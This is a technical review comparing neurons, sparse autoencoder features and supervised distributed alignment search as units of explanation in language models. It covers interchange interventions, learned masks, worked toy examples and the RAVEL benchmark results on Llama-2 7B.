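# Sparse autoencoder features, neurons and supervised alignment compared on causal tests

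## What is being compared: neurons, sparse features and causal variables

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Much of their work concerns language models, and the aim is to recover something like an algorithm: which quantities a model computes between input and output, where it holds them, and how later steps use them. With an open model, researchers can read and overwrite any internal value. But the values have no labels, and a meaningful quantity may be spread across several of them, so researchers must first choose a unit of explanation, and they disagree about which one to use.

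The oldest candidate unit is the single neuron. Many researchers now prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to break the model's internal state into many recurring parts. Others use supervision to find directions in that state. They specify a quantity in advance and search for where the model represents it. The same kind of test works for all three units: the experimenter changes the unit inside a running model and checks whether the output changes as a stated hypothesis predicts.

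### Hidden vectors and neurons

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, for each token position. The most important vectors here are those in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds its result to. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, each of these vectors has 512 numbers. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear function to each number in the result separately. One such function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

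"Neuron" has a strict sense and a loose one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the strict sense, reserving the word for coordinates that the architecture itself makes special. Inside an MLP, the non-linearity acts on one coordinate at a time, which gives the model some incentive to align its concepts with the axes. The residual stream provides no such incentive. The paper explains this using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. If you multiply them by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, you get an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

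*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses "neuron" in the loose sense, to mean any single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a non-linearity precedes it. This includes dimensions of the residual stream, where there is no particular reason to expect individual axes to be meaningful. Neurons would therefore seem to be an easy baseline to beat in these comparisons.

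Even neurons in the strict sense had a poor reputation, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If that neuron fires, an observer learns little about what the model has detected, and changing the neuron's value might disturb several unrelated things.

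The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference between features. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

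Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. These were tiny networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

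Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A model may have no more features than dimensions but represent them at an angle to the axes, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives reason to expect this in the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues found another cause. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Because training reduces the loss, it favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

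These causes call for different remedies. If the features merely sit at an angle to the axes, a rotation can align the axes with them without adding dimensions. If the network has packed in more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, so we need more directions than the vector has coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE supplies the longer list. It takes a hidden vector **x** and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is typical. An encoder first computes an activation for each of *F* features:

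$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the vector from those activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **w**ᵢ holds the encoder weights for feature *i*, **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, and *b*ᵢ and **b** are learned offsets. Thanks to the ReLU, a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Training adjusts all these parameters to minimise

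$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \,\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, to which every active feature adds, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of the directions instead, and they use the same weights for the encoder and decoder.

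Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 MLP neurons, and focused most of their close analysis on a dictionary of 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues report that the SAEs' reconstructions explained "at least 65%" of the variance in the hidden vectors, so up to 35% may have been lost.

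Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the company's summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, says that "there are better units of analysis than individual neurons", and the causal tests examine this claim. Much of the early support for it came from scores of how well people or language models could describe a feature. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads texts on which a feature fires, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored well above the coordinates of the residual stream in early layers, but their advantage over the alternatives shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal experiment, but it mainly compared SAE features with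 principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, so it left open whether the features outperform neurons on causal tests.

The SAE's loss includes no term for what the rest of the model does with the vector, so the SAE learns directions that recur in the data, whether or not later layers use them. Bricken and colleagues note this and consider it an advantage, because downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on the features.

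### Causal variables and interchange interventions

Running that check strictly requires a hypothesis about what the model computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) supplies the formal language for stating one. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that fixes its value given the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged.

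The school algorithm for two-digit addition has four input variables, the tens and ones digits of the two numbers, and one internal variable, the carry. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. (Mueller and colleagues print the condition as "> 10", but a sum of exactly ten also carries.) Adding the carry to the two tens digits gives the leading part of the answer, and the final digit is the last digit of the ones digits' sum. The carry is the causal variable, a quantity in the hypothesised algorithm that may or may not have a counterpart inside the language model.

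The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each variable can be assigned its own group of network features so that changing the variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing those features in the network. The standard test is an interchange intervention, and the preprint of *MIB* (2025) works through one for the carry. The base input is 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 makes 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where 0 + 7 makes 7, so the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on the base input with the carry set to its counterfactual value, the tens digit becomes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, the ones digit is still 2, and the output is 32.

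The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the language model. She runs it on 30 + 47 and records the features that supposedly hold the carry. She then runs it on 17 + 25, overwrites those features with the recorded values at the chosen layer and position, and lets the model finish. An output of 32, which is the wrong answer to both sums, counts as a success. The model would still output 42 if the features had no influence, and it would output 77 if they held everything about 30 + 47. The swap produces 32 only if it changes the carry and leaves the digits as they were, which researchers call disentanglement.

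The features in such a swap need not be coordinates of the hidden vector. Mueller and colleagues describe every method by its featurizer, a function that rewrites the vector in new coordinates. One applies the featurizer, swaps the chosen coordinates and converts back. For neurons the featurizer changes nothing at all; for supervised directions it is a rotation. SAEs fit less neatly, since the conversion back loses part of the vector. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by adding only the difference that the swap makes:

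$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in S} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

where *S* is the set of features to swap, and *c*ⱼ and *c̄*ⱼ are the activations of feature *j* on the base and on the counterfactual input. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays as it was in the base run. If part of the carry lies in that remainder, no choice of SAE features will move it.

One success proves little, so experimenters repeat the swap over a dataset *D* of base and counterfactual pairs (*b*, *c*) and report the share of matches, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

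$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b) \,\right]$$

The left side of the equation is the output of the algorithm 𝓗 on the base, with the variable *X* set to its value on the counterfactual. The right side is the output of the network 𝓝 after the matching swap of its features Π. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

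A small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand gets a perfect score. It decides whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation (both equal or both unequal), using intermediate variables that record whether the shapes in each pair match. Every swap among its 81 possible inputs gave the result the algorithm predicts. When the same kind of network learns the task by training, the algorithm isn't visible in its weights, but Geiger and colleagues report that a learned rotation of its hidden vector recovers the same algorithm.

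Correct outputs don't guarantee that a network implements a given algorithm internally. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes two truth values and is right on all four possible inputs. Two internal variables and sixteen ordered pairs of inputs give 32 interchange interventions. The network departs from the algorithm on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

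The choice of pairs strongly affects IIA. If the base and counterfactual have the same carry, the predicted answer is the base answer, so a swap that has no effect still counts as correct. Such a swap therefore scores above zero on any dataset that contains these pairs, and a score of 50% can mean different things in different experiments. Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model gets the base or the counterfactual wrong, so that a model's inability to add does not count against the features.

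### Why a causal score is harder to earn

Suppose an SAE feature fires exactly when a sum involves a carry. The label "carry feature" would then get an excellent description-based score. But the model might compute the tens digit from another part of the hidden vector and not use this feature, in which case swapping the feature would leave the answer 42 unchanged.

Templeton and colleagues test separately whether the concept is present when a feature fires, which they call specificity, and whether changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is stricter than the second test. Deciding whether behaviour is "relevant" leaves room for judgement, whereas the correct output of an interchange intervention is fixed beforehand, and a swap fails if it disturbs something else along the way. Templeton and colleagues list the lack of rigorous methods for judging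 whether their features capture the model's computations as one of the main limitations of their work.

The drawback of this strictness is that the test is only as good as the hypothesis. A low IIA can mean that the features are bad, or that the model adds in some other way and has no carry to find, a possibility that Mueller and colleagues raise for this task. Comparisons between methods are safer than absolute scores, since every method is tested against the same hypothesis on the same pairs. But if the variable does not exist in the model, a ranking of methods by how well they find it means very little.

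### The two comparisons

The case for SAEs gives reason to expect their features to do better than neurons on causal tests, especially in the residual stream. The comparison is fairly clean because both can use the same kind of learned mask, which uses labelled input pairs to pick which existing features to swap. The difference is the set of features the mask can pick from.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is supervised and uses the labels to build its directions, so it should outperform both neurons and SAE features. It scored best in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a lead they find unsurprising, while SAE features did no better than neurons. The size of the lead is more informative than its existence. A wide gap means that exchanging part of the hidden vector changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, along directions that neither the neurons nor the SAE's dictionary picks out.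 Such a gap would count against the dictionary even if SAE features did beat neurons. How much it counts depends on whether DAS finds directions that the model itself uses, which is disputed.

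## How each method is fitted to a causal variable

Neurons, SAE features and DAS directions are all fitted to the causal variable using the same kind of data. Each training example is a pair of base and counterfactual inputs, labelled with the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts for the swap, such as 32 in the carry example. The language model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only what the experimenter swaps, and the methods differ in how much of this choice is learned.

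### A learned mask over existing features

When the features already exist, whether as neurons, principal components or SAE features, the experimenter only has to pick which ones to swap. Llama-2 7B has 4,096 neurons in each residual-stream vector, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible selections, too many to try. Differential binary masking (DBM), which *MIB* also calls desiderata-based masking, uses gradient descent to choose the features instead.

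DBM gives every feature *i* a trainable number *m*ᵢ. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, set the feature's value during the intervention to

$$f_i' = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\, f_i(b) + \sigma(m_i/T)\, f_i(c)$$

Here *f*ᵢ(*b*) and *f*ᵢ(*c*) are the feature's values on the base and counterfactual inputs, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *T* is a "temperature". The feature keeps its base value if the sigmoid gives 0 and takes its counterfactual value if it gives 1. Anything in between gives a blend that neither run produced. Blending is used because a strict yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient. With a blend, a small change in *m*ᵢ changes the swap slightly, and the effect on the output shows which way to move *m*ᵢ.

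The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the label *y*\*:

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log p\big(y^* \mid b,\ \text{features set to } f'\big)$$

If the model gives "32" a probability of 10% after the swap, the loss is about 2.3, compared with about 0.1 at 90%. Gradients flow from the output back through the frozen model to the mask.

During training, the experimenter lowers the temperature *T*, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. Chaudhary and Geiger lower it from 10 to 0.1. For a feature with *m*ᵢ = 0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.51 at *T* = 10, almost an even blend, and 0.993 at *T* = 0.1, almost a full swap. *MIB* lowers *T* from 1 to 0.01. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) lower it from 0.01 to 10⁻⁷, so their masks are nearly binary from the beginning. In the final test, each feature is either swapped completely or not at all.

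This loss doesn't favor small selections, so they can be very large. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the mask's parameters, with a weight of around 0.001 working best, but *MIB* uses no such term. When Chaudhary and Geiger trained masks on layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the mask for a city's country selected 89% of the neurons, and the mask for its continent selected 12%. A good score for "neurons" therefore means that some subset of coordinates works, possibly most of them, and not that a single neuron represents the country.

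For principal components, the featurizer is a rotation, and the same mask selects among the components. In an early comparison, Huang and colleagues used a DBM mask only for neurons. For principal components and SAE features, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute (say, a city's country) from the features, and kept the features with large weights. This method selects features that correlate with the attribute, whether or not the model uses them. The neurons therefore had the better selection procedure, so a lower score for SAE features is weaker evidence against the features themselves. Chaudhary and Geiger, and later *MIB*, removed this problem by training the same kind of mask on neurons and SAE features. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, also trains a binary mask to move feature values from one city to another.

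### What happens to the part an SAE fails to reconstruct

Any swap of SAE features needs a rule for the part of the vector that the SAE loses. Write **z**_b and **z**_c for the SAE's activations on the base and counterfactual inputs, **z**′ for the mixture that the mask produces, and *D* for the decoder. The rule in *MIB* is

$$\mathbf{h}' = D(\mathbf{z}') + \big(\mathbf{h}_b - D(\mathbf{z}_b)\big)$$

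The bracketed term is the reconstruction error on the base input, which the intervention adds back unchanged. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant offset, this is the same as adding only the difference the swap makes, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

The two extreme masks show what the rule does. If the mask selects nothing, then **z**′ = **z**_b and the formula returns the base vector exactly, so the SAE does no damage merely by being there. If the mask selects every feature, the result is

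$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_c + (\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{e}_c)$$

where **e**_b and **e**_c are the errors on the two inputs. This is not the counterfactual vector. With neurons or any rotation, swapping everything gives **h**_c exactly, but with an SAE even the largest possible swap leaves the base input's error in place.

This is a handicap for SAEs, possibly an unfair one. An alternative is to drop the error and give the model *D*(**z**′) alone, which is how Huang and colleagues define the inverse of their SAE featurizer. They warn that this is a true inverse only if the reconstruction is perfect. Otherwise, the swap also introduces reconstruction error into the vector, and the score reflects both that error and the change in features.

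Chaudhary and Geiger measured the damage from reconstruction alone by replacing GPT-2 small's vectors with SAE reconstructions, without swapping anything. They used only cities whose country and continent the model could give correctly. At layer 1, an SAE from OpenAI preserved about 95% of this accuracy. One by Joseph Bloom preserved 56% for countries and 47% for continents, and one of two SAEs from Apollo preserved almost none. Adding the error back avoids such losses, so overall it is more favorable to SAEs, even though swaps then can't change the part of the vector that is in the error.

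### DAS builds the directions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier work assumed that each causal variable occupied its own group of neurons and searched candidate groups by brute force. DAS drops that assumption and uses gradient descent to find the directions that represent each variable.

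In the form now common, the experimenter fixes a number *k* and trains a matrix *U* whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The intervention is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + U U^{\top} (\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

Reading from right to left, we take the difference between the counterfactual and base vectors, measure it along each of the *k* directions, turn those *k* measurements back into a vector and add that vector to the base. The resulting **h**′ matches the counterfactual along the chosen directions and the base along every direction perpendicular to them. The swap needs no error term because it loses nothing.

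The directions start out random, and training adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = -\sum_{(b,c)} \log p\big(y^* \mid b,\ \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}'\big)$$

This is the mask's loss with *U* in place of *m*. Geiger and colleagues originally learned a full rotation of the vector and swapped its first *k* coordinates. *MIB* learns only the *k* directions it needs, as do Huang and colleagues, because finding all of them takes a lot of computation.

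The formula depends on *U* only through *UU*ᵀ, which stays the same if one rotates the *k* directions among themselves. DAS therefore identifies a subspace that represents one variable, and for *k* above 1 the individual directions inside it have no separate meaning, whereas each SAE feature is supposed to be interpretable on its own.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its two neurons hold the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. To set the first input of the base (false, true) to true, we can swap in the first neuron's value from the counterfactual (true, true). This changes the first neuron from −0.34 to 0.60, while the second stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" when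 it should output "true". Rotating the axes back by 20° puts each input on its own axis. Swapping the value on the first axis then makes the neurons add up to 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true". Someone who tested only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate representation of its two inputs.

Trained networks showed the same pattern. Geiger and colleagues aligned two variables, one for each pair of objects, with the first layer of a 16-neuron network that decides whether the two pairs have the same relation. With DAS, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose from 88% with one direction per variable to 97% with two and 100% with eight. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores are the best of three runs on training data, so they measure how well DAS can fit the variables more than how well the fit generalises.

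They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS used 256 of the 768 dimensions for each of two variables, whether a negation is present and whether one of the differing words entails the other, and reached 100% for both.

In a follow-up to that second result, Geiger and colleagues trained another rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found, looking for a part that held only the identity of one word. In BERT, they found one with 98% IIA. The subspace largely held the identities of two words, from which later layers could compute the entailment. The equality network's subspace did not split into parts this way (the corresponding scores were about 50%). Even a perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a more detailed description of what the subspace holds.

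### Choosing the size, the place and the loss

Training does not choose *k*, the number of directions in the subspace. The swap changes nothing when *k* = 0 and replaces the whole vector when *k* equals the full dimension. In between, a larger subspace is more likely to contain all of the target variable, but also more likely to contain parts of others. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions out of 4,096. Larger subspaces generally changed both the target attribute and other attributes more often, but for most attributes the best balance came from 512 directions or from 2,048, which is half the vector. *MIB* uses from 16 directions for the carry to half the vector for an answer token.

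Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, put the size into the training. Finding the best *k* for a 1,024-dimensional vector would in principle take 1,024 separate runs. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a full rotation and, for each variable *j*, boundaries that mark which of the rotated coordinates belong to it. Coordinate *i* gets the weight

$$M_{j,i} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

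This is close to 1 between the boundaries *b*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ₊₁ and close to 0 outside them. As with DBM, lowering the temperature β sharpens the edges. Chaudhary and Geiger get a similar result by training an ordinary mask together with the rotation.

Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, instructed to say yes only if a price lies between two given amounts. They wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. Two of them compare the price with one or both limits, and their best IIA matched or exceeded the model's 85% accuracy on the task. The other two use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit. Their best IIA was about 72%, compared with roughly 60% for a random rotation, so DAS does not reach a high score for every algorithm that solves the task.

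Another choice is which token's hidden vector to change. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice with a second transformer, which takes as input the target model's hidden vectors and a description such as "the country of a city". It computes which tokens to pair up and how to reflect a fixed set of directions into the subspace for that concept. On facts about cities, laureates, verbs and other things in Llama-3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, against 76.0% for a strong form of DAS with hand-picked tokens. The score averages how often the swap changes the targeted fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation per training epoch as DAS did.

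A method this flexible can also find shortcuts. If HyperDAS had access to which fact the base prompt asks for, it could make an effective swap only when that fact was the target, and score well without isolating a causal variable. Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt to prevent this. The best-scoring version still behaves oddly on cities with three-token names, usually reading the counterfactual value from the last token and writing it into the second-last. A variant that treats the two inputs symmetrically scored only 76.9%.

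The loss itself may also need changing. In the carry task, the basic loss already punishes a swap that also changes the digits. Facts about cities are different, because each prompt asks about only one of them. A swap that turns Paris into Tokyo altogether would correctly change "France" to "Japan", and no loss computed on country prompts alone would register that the language had changed too. Huang and colleagues therefore add prompts about the other attributes, whose answers should stay the same:

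$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{A' \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(A')$$

Here *A* is the target attribute and 𝒜 is the set of all attributes. This "multi-task" loss works for masks as well as for DAS. HyperDAS beat the multi-task DAS baseline.

All these versions of DAS use perpendicular directions, which limits the variables they can separate. If a model stores two variables at an angle of 60° in a plane, no rotation separates them exactly, because a swap along either direction also changes the other variable. A general invertible matrix can separate them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a DAS variant with the invertible matrix (*MM*ᵀ + λ*I*)*S*, where *M* is trainable, *S* is a diagonal matrix of learned signs, and a λ of 0.1 keeps the matrix invertible.

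### Where the labels come in

Calling SAEs unsupervised and DAS supervised is right about how the features come into being, but every method in these comparisons uses labels somewhere.

| Method | What builds the features | What selects among them |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with DBM | The model's own coordinates, no labels | A mask trained on counterfactual labels |
| Principal components with DBM | Variance of the hidden vectors, no labels | A mask trained on counterfactual labels |
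| SAE features with DBM | Reconstruction and sparsity, no labels | A mask trained on counterfactual labels |
| SAE features in Huang and colleagues | Reconstruction and sparsity, no labels | A classifier trained on attribute values |
| DAS | Counterfactual labels | Nothing further, since the swap covers all *k* directions |
| Boundless DAS | Counterfactual labels | Boundaries trained on the same labels |
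| HyperDAS | Counterfactual labels and a text description | The same training, which also picks the tokens |

The methods differ greatly in how many parameters they fit. A mask over the neurons of a 4,096-dimensional vector has 4,096 trainable numbers. A *k*-dimensional subspace of an *n*-dimensional vector has *k*(*n* − *k*) degrees of freedom, or about 65,000 for *k* = 16 and over 4 million for *k* = 2,048. Testing on held-out inputs guards against simple memorisation of the training pairs, but researchers dispute whether a subspace that passes is one the model normally uses. The difference between neurons and SAE features is smaller and favours the SAE, whose mask has more features to choose from (16,384 in Huang and colleagues' SAE).

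### Two variables in two neurons

A small example shows how a mask can fail where DAS succeeds, even when the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly. Let a model hold two binary variables, *X* and *Y*, in two neurons:

$$\mathbf{h} = X\,\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} + Y\,\frac{(1,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A base with *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0 has **h** = (0.71, 0.71), and a counterfactual with *X* = 0 and *Y* = 1 has **h** = (0.71, −0.71). We want to give *X* its counterfactual value and keep *Y* unchanged, so the result should be *X* = 0, *Y* = 0 and **h** = (0, 0).

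| Swap | Resulting vector | *X* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Second neuron | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| DAS along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron has the same value on both inputs, so swapping it does nothing. Swapping the second turns *X* off and *Y* on. A partial swap is no better. If a fraction *m* of the second neuron's value comes from the counterfactual, *X* becomes 1 − *m* and *Y* becomes *m*. For DAS, the component along (1, 1)/√2 is 1 for the base and 0 for the counterfactual. The intervention subtracts one unit of that direction from the base, which leaves (0, 0).

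Principal components help only if the data has the right statistics. If *X* and *Y* are independent and *X* is on half the time but *Y* only a tenth of the time, the hidden vectors vary most along (1, 1)/√2, so the first component is exactly the direction for *X*. If both are on half the time, the variance is the same in every direction, so the method does not single out the directions for *X* and *Y*.

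An SAE could learn one latent for *X* and another for *Y*, and a mask over those two would work perfectly. But it could also learn three latents: "*X* only" with direction (1, 1)/√2, "*Y* only" with direction (1, −1)/√2, and "both" with direction (1, 0). A standard encoder can compute all three, with activations of max(0, *X* − *Y*), max(0, *Y* − *X*) and √2 · max(0, *X* + *Y* − 1). Exactly one latent is active whenever *X* or *Y* is on, and the reconstruction is exact, so reconstruction error can't explain a mask's failure on these latents.

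Now let the base be *X* = *Y* = 1 and the counterfactual *X* = *Y* = 0, and again try to change only *X*. On the base, "both" is active at √2 and the other two latents are zero. On the counterfactual, all three are zero. A mask that includes "both" removes *X* and *Y* together, and a mask that excludes it changes nothing, so no mask removes *X* and keeps *Y*. DAS can do this with the same direction as before.

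The SAE's training loss, however, is lower with the three-latent dictionary. All the directions have length one, so the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the activations. When only one variable is on, the penalty is λ with either dictionary. When both are on, separate latents for *X* and *Y* have activations that sum to 2, while the "both" latent has an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the "both" latent lowers the loss by about 0.59λ every time the variables occur together. In a dictionary of limited size, it would have to compete with other latents for a place. A combination that occurs often is a good candidate for a latent, whether or not the model ever uses it as a unit.

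We can score all three methods on the 16 possible pairs of inputs, counting a swap as correct if it produces exactly the vector for the intended *X* and *Y*. DAS gets all 16. The best mask over the three SAE latents gets 10, failing only on the pairs where both variables are on in one input but not in the other. The best mask over neurons gets 8, by swapping either nothing or everything. So even an SAE with the wrong latents beats these neurons. If a real SAE only ties with neurons, either it has worse problems than one merged latent, such as variables left in its reconstruction error, or the neurons of real models entangle variables less than these two do.

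## Experiments on single tasks: facts about cities and indirect objects

Three studies from 2024 ran this comparison inside trained language models. Two used facts about cities, because a model has to hold a city's country, continent and language in the same hidden vector. The third used sentences in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. The SAEs in these studies are now old and the results are best read as history, but later work still uses the tests.

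### RAVEL: changing one fact and keeping the rest

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL, a dataset about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Every entity has at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Each attribute serves as a causal variable.

Suppose the target is the continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the counterfactual input is a sentence about Tokyo. After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Two scores capture these demands. For a target attribute *A*, a base entity *E* and a counterfactual entity *E*′,

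$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = P\big[\text{answer about } A = A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} P\big[\text{answer about } A^* = A^*_{E}\big]$$

where both answers come from the model after the swap. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

A disentanglement score of 50% is worth almost nothing. A swap that has no effect leaves every other attribute intact and never changes the target, so it scores about 0% on cause, 100% on isolation and 50% overall. A swap that turns Paris into Tokyo altogether gets the opposite scores and the same average. (The exact figures shift a little because the model makes mistakes and because some cities share attributes.)

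Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, keeping 2,800 entities and the prompts on which the model did best, where its accuracy was 94% to 97% depending on the entity type. They changed only the residual stream at the entity's last token, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. One version of the test holds out entities, so a method trained on some cities must work on others, and the other holds out prompt templates.

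The comparison also included a relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), which searches for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. The experimenter then swaps that subspace. The last two columns of the table break down the scores for unseen cities.

| Method | Unseen entities (%) | Unseen prompts (%) | Cities: cause (%) | Cities: isolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
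| Whole vector swapped | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Neurons, mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Neurons, multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that methods trained on counterfactual labels do well and that methods with unsupervised features do poorly. The ranking of the methods supports this, but most scores in the table are close to 50%. Neurons beat SAE features by about three points, and neither does much better than a swap with no effect. Neurons also had the better selection procedure (a learned mask instead of a classifier), so the three-point gap is very weak evidence about which features are better.

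For cities, swapping the chosen SAE features mostly did nothing. Swapping the "language" features, for example, changed the language 5% of the time and left the other attributes alone 92% of the time. Country was an exception, with a cause score of 70% and an isolation score of 40%, close to the results for neurons (71% and 45%). Poor reconstruction can't be the main reason for the low score on cities, because the model still got most facts right when it received the SAE's output without the reconstruction error added back. Either the dictionary lacked suitable features or the classifier missed them.

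The RLAP results show that a fact can be much easier to read from a model than to change. At layer 7, a linear classifier could tell the continent of an unseen city from the hidden vector with 96% accuracy. In the best-scoring setting, swapping RLAP's continent subspace changed the model's answer only 21% of the time. The gap is large, though the two measurements come from different layers and so aren't strictly comparable.

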